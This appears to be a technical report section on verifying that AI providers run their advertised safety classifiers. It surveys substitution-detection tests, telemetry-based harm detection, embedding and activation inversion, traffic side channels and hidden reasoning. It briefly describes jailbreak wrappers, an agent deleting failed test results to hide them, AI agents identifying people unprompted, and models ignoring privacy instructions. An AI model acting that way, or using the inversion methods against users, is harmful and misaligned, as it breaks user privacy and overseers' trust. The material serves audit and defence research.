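The results also extend to other users only if the provider treats the auditor like everyone else. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses the term benchmark evasion for recognising likely audit prompts and giving only those the advertised service. Public benchmarks are the easiest to recognise. New prompts are safer, but an account that sends 1,000 requests about weapons in one afternoon still stands out. If the provider ran version 7 only for the auditor's account, her 2,000 results would look the same as if it ran version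 7 for everyone, even though that version would cover only 0.2% of the day's million requests.

Test prompts can also reveal which version handled a request, even if the versions have similar error rates. In the earlier example, where a fifth of the servers still ran version 6, an auditor could send prompts that version 6 blocks and version 7 allows. If requests reach servers at random, 14 such prompts have about a 96% chance of reaching at least one old server. The auditor would need to have found these prompts before the update, or have access to both versions.

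In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) sent test queries to shadow APIs, which resell access to models such as GPT-5 in regions where the official service is unavailable and don't document where requests go. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers and tested three in depth. Depending on the endpoint, harmfulness scores were up to about 0.23 points lower than the official model's or nearly twice as high. Measuring a model's safety through one of these services could therefore make the model seem either safer or more harmful than it is.

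Zhang and colleagues also compared the answers of 24 endpoints with the known "fingerprints" of particular models. Eleven failed the comparison and three more deviated substantially. The researchers regard a match with another model as evidence, but not proof, of substitution, and caution that an endpoint that passes may behave differently later.

### Which model is answering?

An auditor also needs to know which main model is running, because the safety layer may depend on it. For example, a classifier trained on one model's activations may be useless on another's. Even without changing models, a provider can save money by quantising the model, which stores its weights with fewer bits and slightly changes its answers.

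Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, detect such changes by comparing two piles of answers to the same prompts, one from the service and one from a trusted copy of the model. For each pair of answers to a prompt, the test counts the positions where both have the same token. It then computes

D = S(reference, reference) + S(service, service) − 2 × S(reference, service)

where S is the average number of matches. If two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, two service answers at 14, and mixed pairs at 11, D is 12 + 14 − 22 = 4. To find out whether chance could explain this, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the piles many times and recompute D. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value as large, she concludes that the models or their settings differ.

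In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test detected quantisation and watermarking with a median power (the probability of detecting a real change) of 77.4%. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models and flagged 11, for less than $1 per audit. One company's version of Llama-3 8B differed from the published weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo does. The test doesn't identify the cause of a difference, which may be a software error.

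The test becomes much weaker if the provider substitutes the model on only some requests. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from 70-billion-weight Llama models with answers from their 8-bit versions. With 20% of the answers from the 8-bit version, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, no more often than it would for an honest provider. Other text-only methods did no better at detecting quantisation. Classifiers trained to tell the two versions apart were right about half the time, and a model asked about itself typically named its family and developer but not its precision. The probabilities a model assigns to its tokens give a stronger signal, but many providers don't disclose them.

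*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) made considerable progress on detecting low rates of model substitution. An honest provider may choose its own temperature (which controls how random the answers are), repetition penalties and default instructions. These settings shift all the answers together, whereas a substitute model produces individual answers that look odd. The method therefore scores how improbable each answer is under a local copy of the claimed model. It then fits one temperature to the whole batch to correct for the common shift, and counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations out.

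With 200 requests and 10% substitution, this method had a power of at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings. It falsely flagged each of 26 honest endpoints in at most 6.9% of audits. Adapted versions of two older tests, including Gao and colleagues', had no power under the same conditions with short answers. But when an older Qwen model, served from its developer's own platform, replaced a newer one on long answers, the method detected the substitution in at most 7% of audits, even at a substitution rate of 25%.

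At 5% substitution, statistical power ranged from zero to 96%, and none of these studies tested a 1% rate. At that rate, a provider with a million daily requests would substitute the model on 10,000 of them, but a batch of 200 would contain only about two substituted answers.

The method also needs the weights of the claimed model, so outsiders can't use it to audit closed models such as Astra and Fable 5. A safety layer can also lead to a false accusation. One provider openly adds its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. If a provider adds safety instructions to every conversation, the auditor has to include them in her reference copy.

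### Spot checks with IMMACULATE

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) combines disguised test queries with proofs. The provider has to commit to logits (the model's scores for possible next tokens) as evidence before it learns which requests came from the auditor.

1. The provider publishes a hash of the model's full-precision version.
2. As the live model answers a request, software records the logits behind each choice of token. In a model with several expert modules, it also records the scores behind the choice of experts. The provider returns the answer with a commitment to this record.
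3. The auditor sends a query that looks like any customer's. Once she has the answer and the commitment, she identifies herself and asks for a proof.
4. The provider runs the full-precision model on the same query and forces it to make the choices the live model made. It proves that these choices follow from the committed logits, that the answer and the reported token count follow from the choices, and how far the two sets of logits were apart at each step.
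5. The auditor sees the distances but not the logits or weights. She flags the request if too many distances exceed a limit.

The forced choices keep the two runs comparable despite rounding differences.

One of the distance measures, total variation, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the live model gives two tokens 60% and 40%, and the full-precision model gives them 55% and 45%, the distance is 0.05. For LLaMA3-70B, ordinary 16-bit arithmetic produced distances above 0.1 at 0.017% of steps. The figure was 1.7% for 8-bit arithmetic and 11% when the smaller LLaMA3-8B replaced the model.

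Guo and colleagues set the limits so that fewer than one in 100,000 honest requests would trigger a flag, a rate they extrapolated from a few thousand requests. At that setting, a check detected a substituted model 42% to 99% of the time, but detected 8-bit arithmetic only 1.3% to 10.3% of the time. Even the low rates can be enough if the provider cheats often. If it cheats on 10% of requests and a check catches 1% of those, each query has a 0.1% chance of exposing it. By the sampling formula, 2,995 queries give a 95% chance of at least one detection. If the provider cheats on only 1% of requests, the auditor needs about 30,000 queries for the same chance.

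Recording and committing to the logits reduced the service's throughput by 0.3% to 1.0%. Verification was 400 to 900 times slower than ordinary inference. Guo and colleagues consider this slowdown negligible because a large service may answer billions of requests a day and prove only a few thousand. But for the smaller provider in the running example, verifying 3,000 requests would take as long as answering 1.2 to 2.7 million, which is more than the whole day's traffic. The slow part can, however, run on ordinary processors instead of GPUs.

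The prototype also ran its verification inside an Intel enclave instead of using a zero-knowledge proof, so its results depend on the hardware assumptions described in the previous section.

IMMACULATE assumes that the provider can't tell the auditor's queries from customers' queries before it answers. Letting users request audits too would make this assumption more plausible. Users already receive a commitment with each answer, and the design lets the provider delete the underlying record after a set period if nobody requests an audit.

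Guo and colleagues tested language models, and part of their reasoning may not apply to safety classifiers. They argue that a provider gains nothing by committing to invented logits, because any practical method of inventing better ones would itself be a better model. But a safety classifier probably gives nearly every ordinary request a score close to zero. A provider could then skip the classifier and report a fixed score near zero, which would usually be close to the true one. To detect this, the auditor would have to include prompts with high scores, which are the ones most likely to reveal that she is testing.

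### Re-running a request

Checking an answer is simpler if the verifier can run the model herself, but a model usually picks its tokens partly at random. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by using the seed that generates the random numbers, since anyone with the same seed can reproduce them.

Suppose the model scores "yes" at 2.0 and "no" at 1.5, and the seed adds 0.1 to the first and 0.9 to the second. "No" then has the higher total, 2.4 to 2.1. If the provider's answer contains "yes" at that position, the discrepancy is 0.3. Rounding sometimes causes small discrepancies, so the verifier averages them over many tokens. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method distinguished 4-bit weights from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens.

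A second version compares compressed activations, and 2 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that matching activations show only that the model could have processed the text, not that it generated the text.

All these comparisons require the weights and the plaintext. The expected token depends on everything before it, including any hidden instructions, so a verifier with only a hash of the prompt could not compute it. DiFR is therefore useful to a provider checking its own servers or a user checking an open model on her own prompts. An outside auditor would have to read users' requests to use it on them.

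Users can already run spot checks at temperature zero, where the model always picks the highest-scoring token, so no seed is needed. Karvonen and colleagues warn that these checks catch honest mistakes but not a provider that serves only temperature-zero requests properly.

Re-running an open safety classifier such as Llama Guard 3 could be even easier. If the classifier's output is a single score, there is no random choice to reproduce. A user who kept her prompt could compute the score and compare the resulting decision with the one on her receipt.

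### Inferring harm from the work of the experts

Telemetry lets an auditor examine real traffic without seeing any text. *ROUTESCAN* (Lv, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this for mixture-of-experts models, in which a router in each layer sends every token to a few of many expert modules. Different prompts put different amounts of work on each expert. The number of GPU threads an expert uses rises in proportion to the tokens it receives, so standard profiling tools can measure its load.

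RouteScan uses the measurements taken while the model processes the prompt, before it generates any output. It converts each expert's load into a share of the layer's total, so that long and short prompts are comparable. It also adds four figures per layer that describe how many experts were active and how evenly the load was spread among them. A linear classifier, trained on prompts labelled harmful or harmless, converts these values into a risk score.

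Lv and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B-Chat, GPT-OSS-20b and OLMoE-1B-7B on two types of GPU. Each time, they held back one collection of harmful prompts and trained on others. The AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, was above 0.91 in every case. They also tested Qwen and DeepSeek on jailbreak wrappers, which are text placed around a harmful request to get it past the safety measures. The AUROC was above 0.95 for kinds of wrapper absent from the training data.

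The harmless prompts were copies of the harmful ones with the dangerous words replaced. This prevents the classifier from succeeding on sentence structure alone, but such prompts don't resemble ordinary traffic. In the jailbreak test, only the harmful prompts had a wrapper, so the classifier may have partly detected the wrapper rather than the harmful intent.

### False alarms among a million requests

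The AUROC doesn't show how many alarms would be false in practice. Lv and colleagues report accuracy A and the F1 score at a fixed threshold of 0.5. As their tests paired each harmful prompt with a harmless one, the share of harmful prompts caught, h, and the share of harmless prompts flagged, f, follow from these figures:

- h = F1 × (1 − A) / (1 − F1)
- f = h + 1 − 2A

With DeepSeek running on the newer GPU, the F1 score on the AdvBench collection is 0.9561 and accuracy (A) is 0.9577. These scores imply that 92.1% of harmful requests are flagged (h), along with 0.59% of harmless ones (f). The table shows what these rates would produce across the provider's million daily requests if 1 in 1,000 is harmful, alongside the results for a much harder case.

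| | DeepSeek on AdvBench | GPT-OSS on CatHarmfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.9985 | 0.9276 |
| Harmful prompts caught | 92.1% | 91.1% |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 0.59% | 20.4% |
| True alarms per day | about 920 | about 910 |
| False alarms per day | about 5,850 | about 204,000 |
| False alarms per true alarm | about 6 | about 224 |

Even in the favourable case, six of every seven people whose prompts a reviewer opened would have asked something harmless. If only 1 request in 10,000 were harmful, about 64 alarms would be false for each true one. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but also miss more harmful requests. The 0.59% false-alarm rate is also uncertain. If the harmless test set were the same size as AdvBench's set of 520 harmful prompts, that rate would correspond to only about 3 false alarms.

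An auditor who uses only the daily total of alarms doesn't have to open prompts, but can't reliably tell whether a provider that reports 2,000 blocks is missing much more. An error of 0.1 percentage points in the false-alarm rate changes the total by about 1,000, as many as all the harmful requests that day. A sudden rise in alarms among allowed requests would be more informative, though a change in what users ask about could also cause it.

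### What else telemetry reveals, and who supplies it

Lv and colleagues tested RouteScan's privacy on medical prompts based on synthetic clinical notes. They trained a program to reconstruct each prompt from its telemetry. The reconstructions shared little wording with the originals, scoring 0.16 out of 1 for word overlap. The program recovered no exact names, dates or clinical values. A language model judged 54 of the reconstructions and found no sensitive fact from the original in any of them.

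Some broader information was still measurable. A classifier trained to recognise prompts about cancer had an AUROC of 0.746 on types of scenario it hadn't seen in training. When it was at least 90% confident, it was right only about half the time, while labelling every prompt as cancer-related would have been right 31% of the time. Apparent signals of an illness's severity or recency disappeared in new scenarios.

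These results show that particular attacks failed, which is much weaker than a zero-knowledge guarantee. RouteScan works because the experts' loads depend on what a prompt is about, whether or not it is harmful. Someone with the same telemetry could change the training labels and retrain it to detect prompts about cancer, union activity or religion. Lv and colleagues cite earlier work that used similar hardware traces to compromise users' privacy. The raw loads also reveal the prompt's length. If a layer sends each token to 6 experts and the loads add up to 600, the prompt has 100 tokens.

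The danger is greatest if the auditor keeps detailed telemetry for individual users, because she can apply better methods to it later. The provider could instead run an agreed detector itself and release only the daily total, but the auditor would then depend even more on the provider's honesty.

The auditor already depends heavily on the provider, because the provider collects the telemetry. Lv and colleagues assume that the provider follows the audit protocol. RouteScan would not reveal whether the provider had left out some requests or submitted measurements from harmless ones instead. To detect this, the auditor would need an independent count of requests, along with either attested measuring software or a measuring device outside the provider's control.

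Even accurate telemetry measures the main model's work, not version 7's. If version 7 blocks a prompt before the main model reads it, the main model does no work on that prompt to measure. If the main model reads a prompt and the telemetry suggests harm, version 7 may have wrongly allowed the prompt or may never have run.

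## How much embeddings, activations and traffic patterns reveal

The expert loads that RouteScan uses are an example of a common compromise, in which the provider keeps the text and gives the auditor data derived from it. A provider could also give her an embedding of each blocked request, so she can see which topics version 7 blocks. Other options are the activations its classifier used, a log of traffic sizes and times, or the conversations with names removed. Researchers have tested how much of the original text each of these reveals, and the results range from a hint of the topic to the exact prompt.

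### Embeddings

A text embedding represents a whole text as a single list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Companies often store embeddings in databases, assuming that nobody can turn them back into words.

*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) showed that short texts can be recovered from their embeddings. The method, Vec2Text, requires the embedding and the ability to run the embedding model on other texts. Attackers first train a language model on pairs of texts and embeddings to make a rough guess at the hidden text. They embed the guess and compare it with the target embedding. A second model then rewrites the guess to bring its embedding closer to the target, and the process repeats up to 50 times. Embedding five million passages for the training cost about $35 at 2023 prices.

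Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, applied the method to newer commercial models from OpenAI and Mistral.

| Embedding model | Hidden text | Recovered exactly | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | Wikipedia, 32 tokens | 92% | Morris and colleagues |
| OpenAI ada-002 | web text, about 32 tokens | 61% | Morris and colleagues |
| OpenAI ada-002 | web text, about 81 tokens | 8% | Morris and colleagues |
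| GTR-base | hospital notes, 32 tokens | 26% | Morris and colleagues |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | health prompts, 60–80 characters | 47% | Elaasar and Lopes |
| Mistral mistral-embed | health prompts, 60–80 characters | 32% | Elaasar and Lopes |
| GTR-base | health prompts, 60–80 characters | 15% | Elaasar and Lopes |

The 2026 figures don't show that embeddings have become safer. Elaasar and Lopes allowed at most five rounds of correction and used a simpler search, and recovery from GTR-base, the one model in both studies, was also much lower under their conditions. Their health prompts often followed set patterns such as "What are the symptoms of", which may have made them easier to recover than other text. The recovery rate for OpenAI's model on general instructions was 24.5%.

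The rate of exact recovery also understates the harm. Vec2Text got only about a quarter of the hospital notes exactly right, but it recovered 89% of the full names in them, which were invented. At 81 tokens, the reconstructions still shared most of their words with the originals.

Newer attacks require less preparation. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) recovered the main meaning of texts without training a separate model for each kind of embedding. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) translated embeddings from an unknown model into those of a known one, without access to the unknown model or matching pairs of texts. The translations were good enough to infer facts about the documents, so a provider can't rely on the secrecy of its embedding model to protect them.

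### Activations and injectivity

A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. For example, assigning passport numbers to people is injective because no two people get the same number. If the function that turns prompts into activations is injective, the activations contain enough information to identify the prompt.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with probability one, two different prompts give different activations at the last token. Many researchers had assumed otherwise, because transformers contain steps that can merge different lists of numbers, such as rescaling them to a standard size. The proof applies to sequences of tokens from a fixed vocabulary rather than to arbitrary lists of numbers, so there are only finitely many possible prompts up to a given length.

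The theorem covers decoder-only transformers, the usual design for chatbots. It assumes that the network's functions are all smooth in a strict mathematical sense, that the weights start out random, and that training consists of a finite number of ordinary gradient steps. For any two different prompts, the squared distance between their activations is a function of the weights that is smooth in the same sense. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that random weights have no chance of falling in. Nikolaou and colleagues ruled out the first case by showing how to construct, for any two prompts, weights that give them different activations. They also proved that training doesn't move the weights into the set where the distance is zero.

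A developer could still break the property on purpose, for instance by giving two tokens identical starting vectors. The proof also doesn't cover quantised models. No two of the 100,000 prompts tested (about 5 billion pairs) had the same activations, and quantised models passed similar tests.

Injectivity alone doesn't make a prompt recoverable. SHA-256 also gives a different string for every file anyone has tried, yet nobody knows a practical way to reverse it. Activations are easier to reverse because each position's activations depend only on the tokens up to that point, so an attacker can recover the prompt one token at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SipIt, tries possible first tokens until the model produces matching activations, then moves to the second. With a vocabulary of 32,000, a ten-token prompt takes at most 320,000 trials, while guessing the whole prompt at once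 could take about 10⁴⁵.

SipIt recovered all 100 test prompts exactly from the small model GPT-2, taking 28 seconds on average for 20 tokens. It also made no errors on two larger models with 4-bit weights. On one of them, Mistral-7B, a ten-token prompt took about 112 seconds on one GPU. At that rate, a 1,000-token prompt would take at least three hours, so recovering one person's prompt is practical, though recovering a whole day's log would be slow.

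### When activations amount to the prompt

To recover a prompt, SipIt needs the model's weights and the activations at every position in one layer. An auditor with both effectively has the prompt, and anyone can download an open model's weights. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that a company that stores or transmits such activations is handling users' text and should have the same data-protection duties. According to the theorem, the last token's activations alone also identify the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method of recovering it to future work.

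An auditor of a closed model doesn't have its weights, but she could instead train a decoder to recover text from activations. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) notes that this requires texts paired with their activations. An audit could supply these pairs by accident if the provider gave the auditor activations for her own test prompts as well as for users' requests. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) reports attacks, with and without access to the model's weights, that recovered prompts of up to 4,112 tokens. The tests included medical dialogues, and the attacks worked even on activations from deep in the network.

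Related records carry the same risk. Services often cache some of the numbers a model computes from a prompt to avoid processing the same text again. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) describes earlier work in which the cache of a single layer was enough to recover the prompt. According to *PTP* (2026), a model's probabilities for the next token also contain a lot of information about the preceding text. IMMACULATE avoids this problem by showing the auditor only the distances between two sets of logits.

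### Pooling, projection, noise and single scores

The provider can release less by pooling the activations, for example averaging them over all positions. A 1,000-token prompt with 4,096 numbers per token gives about 4.1 million numbers in each layer, and pooling reduces them to 4,096. SipIt then fails because it has to match each position separately. The pooled vector resembles a text embedding, so short prompts could still be recovered almost exactly, while long ones should leak mainly their subject and some of their wording.

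Even the activations at one token position can contain a specific secret. *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (2026) gave the model Qwen3-8B secret four-digit PINs. It then trained a linear probe, a classifier that takes weighted sums of activations, to identify the digits from the first token the model generated. On 30 PINs that weren't in the training data, the probe identified the first digit from that token's activations 97.8% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, and averaged about 80% across all four digits.

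Projection keeps fewer numbers, or fewer combinations of them. A narrow enough projection sets a mathematical limit on what any attacker can recover. *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (2026) proves such a limit and also shows how a weaker defence can look effective. That defence added a learned correction to the activations but also passed the originals through. The attacker used to train the defence recovered about 50% of tokens, but a newly trained attacker recovered more than 85%. A provider that claims its altered activations are safe should therefore test them against attackers that weren't used to train the defence.

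Adding noise to embeddings has a similar weakness. Morris and colleagues found a noise level that cut their reconstruction score to 13% of its original value while making search results only 2% worse, but their attack wasn't designed for noisy embeddings. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) presents one that first learns to remove the noise. *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) presents a defense that concentrates the noise on the parts of an embedding that reveal what a user wants to hide. It reports that this defense leaks less information and keeps embeddings more useful than two standard methods based on differential privacy.

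SipIt still works if the noise added to activations is less than half the distance between the closest candidates. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* found that attackers could still reconstruct text with a similar meaning even when differentially private noise was strong enough to significantly degrade the model's answers. Activations with that much noise would be of little use to an auditor checking a classifier but would still reveal what the user had asked.

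Another option is to rotate the embeddings with a secret matrix, which keeps the distances between them but hides their original coordinates. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) tested this on 500 embeddings that a database had marked as deleted but still stored. Reconstructions from the rotated embeddings scored 0.073 for overlap with the original wording. Undoing the rotation raised the score to 0.215, about the same as without any protection. Rotation therefore protects users only if the auditor can't obtain the matrix, which the server has to store. *Privacy from Symmetry* uses a similar rotation for activations and acknowledges that an attacker might learn to align the two sets of coordinates.

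A classifier's single score is much safer to disclose than the activations it came from. These inversion studies didn't measure the leakage from such a score, but its size limits how much it can reveal. A 16-bit score can take 65,536 values, so at best it would narrow a million equally likely prompts to about 15. Rounded to four bands, it would leave about 250,000. Without rounding, an auditor who can run the classifier could also confirm a guess at the prompt by checking that it gets exactly the same score, much as she could with an unsalted hash.

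How much a probe reveals also depends on who chooses it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes probes as originally a method for finding out what a model's activations contain. An auditor who could replace a weapons probe with her own could test for a digit of a PIN, so the provider should commit to the probe before the audit and release only one rounded score per request.

### Sizes and times

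Audit logs usually record the length and timing of each request and answer. Encryption doesn't hide these details, since an encrypted message is about as long as the original. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), a Microsoft study, measured how much someone can learn from these details by watching encrypted chatbot traffic.

Chatbots typically stream an answer a few tokens at a time, so an observer sees a series of small packets. McDonald and Bar Or sent 28 commercial models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, each repeated 100 times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering questions from packet sizes and the gaps between packets, then tested the classifiers on versions that weren't in the training data.

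The area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100% when a classifier finds every target without a false alarm, was above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. Google's Gemini models scored 82% to 84%, perhaps because they sent many tokens at once.

The study also projects that if one conversation in 10,000 were about the topic, an observer could find 5% to 20% of these conversations on many of the models with no false alarms. But 11,716 background questions are too few to show that there would be no false alarms. In the running example, 100 of the million requests would be about money laundering, and a classifier that found 20% of them would raise 20 true alarms. If it also wrongly flagged one in 50,000 of the other requests, it would raise about 20 false alarms. At that error rate, it would probably flag none of the background questions. The experiment also covered only one topic.

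OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some other providers declined or didn't respond. The main results all predate these fixes. OpenAI and Microsoft now add random-length text to each streamed piece. On one model hosted by Microsoft, this padding lowered the attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending five tokens at a time or adding fake packets had similarly small effects on another model. McDonald and Bar Or still think the padding probably removes the practical risk from current attacks.

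Padding protects users from someone watching the network, but it doesn't help if the provider hands over a log of the true lengths. A log with one line per request reveals less than a full packet record, though the total length can still be informative. McDonald and Bar Or describe earlier work in which the number of output tokens revealed the language of a translation. A standard refusal message would also be recognisable by its length, even if its hash were salted.

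The auditor rarely needs exact lengths or times. The log could round times to the hour and lengths up to the next power of two, so that answers of 700 and 1,000 tokens would both appear as 1,024.

### Conversations with the names removed

Removing names leaves most of the text readable, so the auditor can still judge whether a block was justified, but the remaining details may identify the user. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on interviews with scientists about their use of AI, which Anthropic had published after removing identifying details. An AI agent with web search examined 33 of the transcripts and named 11 people, and the researchers judged 9 of these answers correct. In a separate test on 338 users of the forum Hacker News, the agent identified 67%, and 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each search cost $1 to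 $4.

Both groups were unusually easy to identify, because scientists publish papers about the work they described and the Hacker News users had linked their profiles to LinkedIn before the researchers removed the links. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) searched all 1,250 interviews in Anthropic's collection, most of which were not with scientists, and found 43 matches (3.4%).

To test defences, Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people with public web pages, so they knew who each interview was about. The best AI systems named the right person in about 48% of cases. Three open-weight models named 15% to 28% without web search, using only what they had learned in training.

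Wen and Li then tried several defences on 143 interviews in which at least one system had already named the right person. When software masked the names of people, places and organisations, the average success rate of 12 systems fell from 75% to 62%, but at least one system still named the right person in 85% of the interviews. Adding paraphrasing lowered the average to 46%. Removing the phrases that a specially trained model rated as most identifying lowered it to 35%, and replacing details with false ones lowered it to 34%. But false details could also change whether a request looked harmful.

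Ordinary chats are shorter and usually contain less about a person's career. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave an agent 30 masked ChatGPT conversations with personal context. It correctly named one person, from a research group of at most 12 possible users, by combining clues about workplace, research topic and the timing of events. One case is not enough to estimate how often this would happen.

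Ko and colleagues also found that an agent may identify people without being asked. In artificial datasets that each contained one hidden match, Claude 4.5 found the match in 70% to 80% of cases during an ordinary analysis task. An auditor who uses AI to review masked conversations could therefore learn identities by accident. Instructions not to identify anyone reduced the rate to about 7%.

The risk grows if someone already has other conversations by the same users. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils et al., 2026) compared anonymous chats with earlier ones from known users. Its method was set to wrongly match at most 10% of users who weren't in the known group. It correctly linked at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of about 30 users of coding assistants. Among 500 to 1,500 users of a general chatbot, it did so for up to about 10%. Rewriting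 the prompts to hide personal details and writing style barely helped.

At the lower rate, with 1,000 known users and 1,000 strangers, the method would correctly link about 100 people and wrongly match as many as 100 others. A wrong match to a request about weapons could seriously harm someone.

### Ranking what an auditor might receive

The table's order is partly a judgment because the studies tested different tasks. It also assumes that scores, receipts and counts have the protections described above. RouteScan's expert loads would probably rank near packet sizes and times.

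| The auditor receives | Measured leakage | Execution claim | Coverage claim | Quality claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | everything | good, if she can re-run version 7 | needs an outside count | best evidence |
| Activations for every token | exact prompts in SipIt's tests, given the weights | good for a classifier that uses them | needs an outside count | little without recovering the text |
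| Text without names | most wording; 9 of 33 scientists identified | fair, since masking can change a score | needs an outside count | good |
| One embedding per request | 8% to 92% of short texts exactly | weak | needs an outside count | shows topics, not errors |
| Packet sizes and times | one topic, with high accuracy on most models before the fixes | weak | helps to count requests | none |
| One rounded score per request | not measured; 2 bits with four bands | good with a proof | needs an outside count | weak without labels |
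| Salted receipt with the decision | not measured; at most 1 bit, plus rounded time | good with a proof or attestation | needs an outside count | none |
| One daily total with noise | not measured; limited by differential privacy | none | a rough check against an outside count | very little |

Activations and embeddings are poorly suited to most audits because they can reveal nearly as much as the text, yet the auditor can't easily use them to judge whether a decision was right. Salted receipts reveal far less and, with a proof or attestation, are better evidence that the safety layer ran.

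To check the quality claim, the auditor needs readable text from only some users. The provider could give her receipts for all 1,000,000 requests and let her read a random sample of 300 under strict access rules, which would expose 0.03% of the day's requests. The sample would probably contain at most a few harmful requests, so she would still need her own test prompts.

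## What can be checked about hidden reasoning

An auditor allowed to read a sample of conversations usually sees only the prompts and answers. The provider keeps the chain of thought, which is often the longest part of the record. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a request to OpenAI's o4-mini in which the prompt had 130 tokens, the visible answer 326 and the hidden reasoning 2,624.

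### Why providers hide it

Hiding the reasoning protects the provider against distillation. Wang and colleagues add that outsiders could use the reasoning to replicate a company's agents. Reasoning is also long and full of false starts that many users don't want to read.

Hidden reasoning can also contain material that the provider wouldn't allow in an answer. *Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which open models such as DeepSeek-R1 wrote harmful content in their reasoning and then gave a safe answer. A provider that displayed the reasoning would have to filter it as well.

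Providers also have a safety reason to hide reasoning. If users could read it, the provider would be tempted to train the model to keep it polite and within policy, and the text would then reveal less about what the model was doing. OpenAI gave this reason in 2024 when it launched o1, its first reasoning model, and also acknowledged that it wanted to protect its competitive advantage. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call the monitoring of reasoning promising but imperfect and possibly fragile. They recommend that developers consider how their decisions affect it.

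When a model's reasoning is hidden, the auditor loses evidence about why the model did something. Suppose an AI agent deletes a file of failed test results. The log of its actions looks the same whether it was tidying up or hiding the failures, and the reasoning may be the only text that shows which it was.

### Summaries, bills and encrypted copies

Wang and colleagues report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic give users a summary of the reasoning but charge for the full text. A summary can leave out a sentence an auditor needs, and she has no original to compare it with. According to the companies' documentation, OpenAI bills hidden reasoning as output, and Google's price covers output and thinking tokens together. The customer therefore also learns how many tokens the provider says the model wrote.

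Some programming interfaces also return the reasoning in encrypted form. The customer's software can't read it but sends it back with the next request, so the model can continue from its earlier reasoning without the provider storing the conversation. OpenAI has offered this to customers whose data it doesn't retain.

An encrypted copy of the reasoning could help an audit, because the customer could produce it after an incident and the provider could decrypt it. But only the provider has the key, and with common encryption methods, someone who chooses the keys can prepare a text that decrypts to one message under one key and a different message under another. If the provider also returned a cryptographic commitment to the reasoning, it couldn't substitute another text later.

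Providers use the full reasoning themselves. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, writes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers typically use one frontier AI agent to monitor another, reviewing both its actions and its reasoning. A provider may therefore tell an auditor that a monitor read the reasoning behind all 1,000,000 requests in a day.

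### Personal data in the reasoning

The reasoning often repeats what users want to keep private, so reading even some of it to check this claim could expose that information. Green and colleagues tested 13 models as personal assistants, using 20 invented people with 26 facts about each, such as age and health conditions. A model had to decide whether a particular fact was appropriate to share, for instance with a restaurant taking a booking.

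The eight reasoning models were instructed to write placeholders such as "name" in their reasoning instead of the real data, but they rarely complied. They used a placeholder in at most 5.4% of their reasoning traces and private data in 19% to 78%. Most of the leaks that the researchers examined by hand were simple repetition. For example, when asked whether to share a user's age, the model began by writing down the age.

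When the researchers forced three of the models to write 1,050 tokens of reasoning instead of 175, the answers revealed less private data, but the share of reasoning traces containing private data rose by about 12 percentage points. Hiding the reasoning doesn't fully contain the data, because the models continued reasoning in their final answers 5.55% of the time.

Green and colleagues tested only open models, since many closed ones don't reveal their raw reasoning. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) found the same problem in four more recent model families. In 3% to 49% of replies, protected information appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. Telling the models not to repeat personal data made no significant difference.

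Masking private details in a model's reasoning before it writes its answer can make the model less useful. When Green and colleagues did this, the usefulness score fell by 8.13 points on average, while the privacy score rose by 3.13. In an audit, the provider can avoid this loss by masking a copy of the reasoning after the answer is finished. The masking software may still miss details. In the 2026 tests, models that reasoned in English sometimes translated German, French or Italian records, so a search for the original words would miss the translated details.

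### Counting tokens with CoIn

The length of hidden reasoning is easier to check than its content. Researchers have studied length mainly because users pay for tokens they can't see, but it also matters for safety. A monitor that read only the first 500 of o4-mini's 2,624 reasoning tokens would have missed 81% of them.

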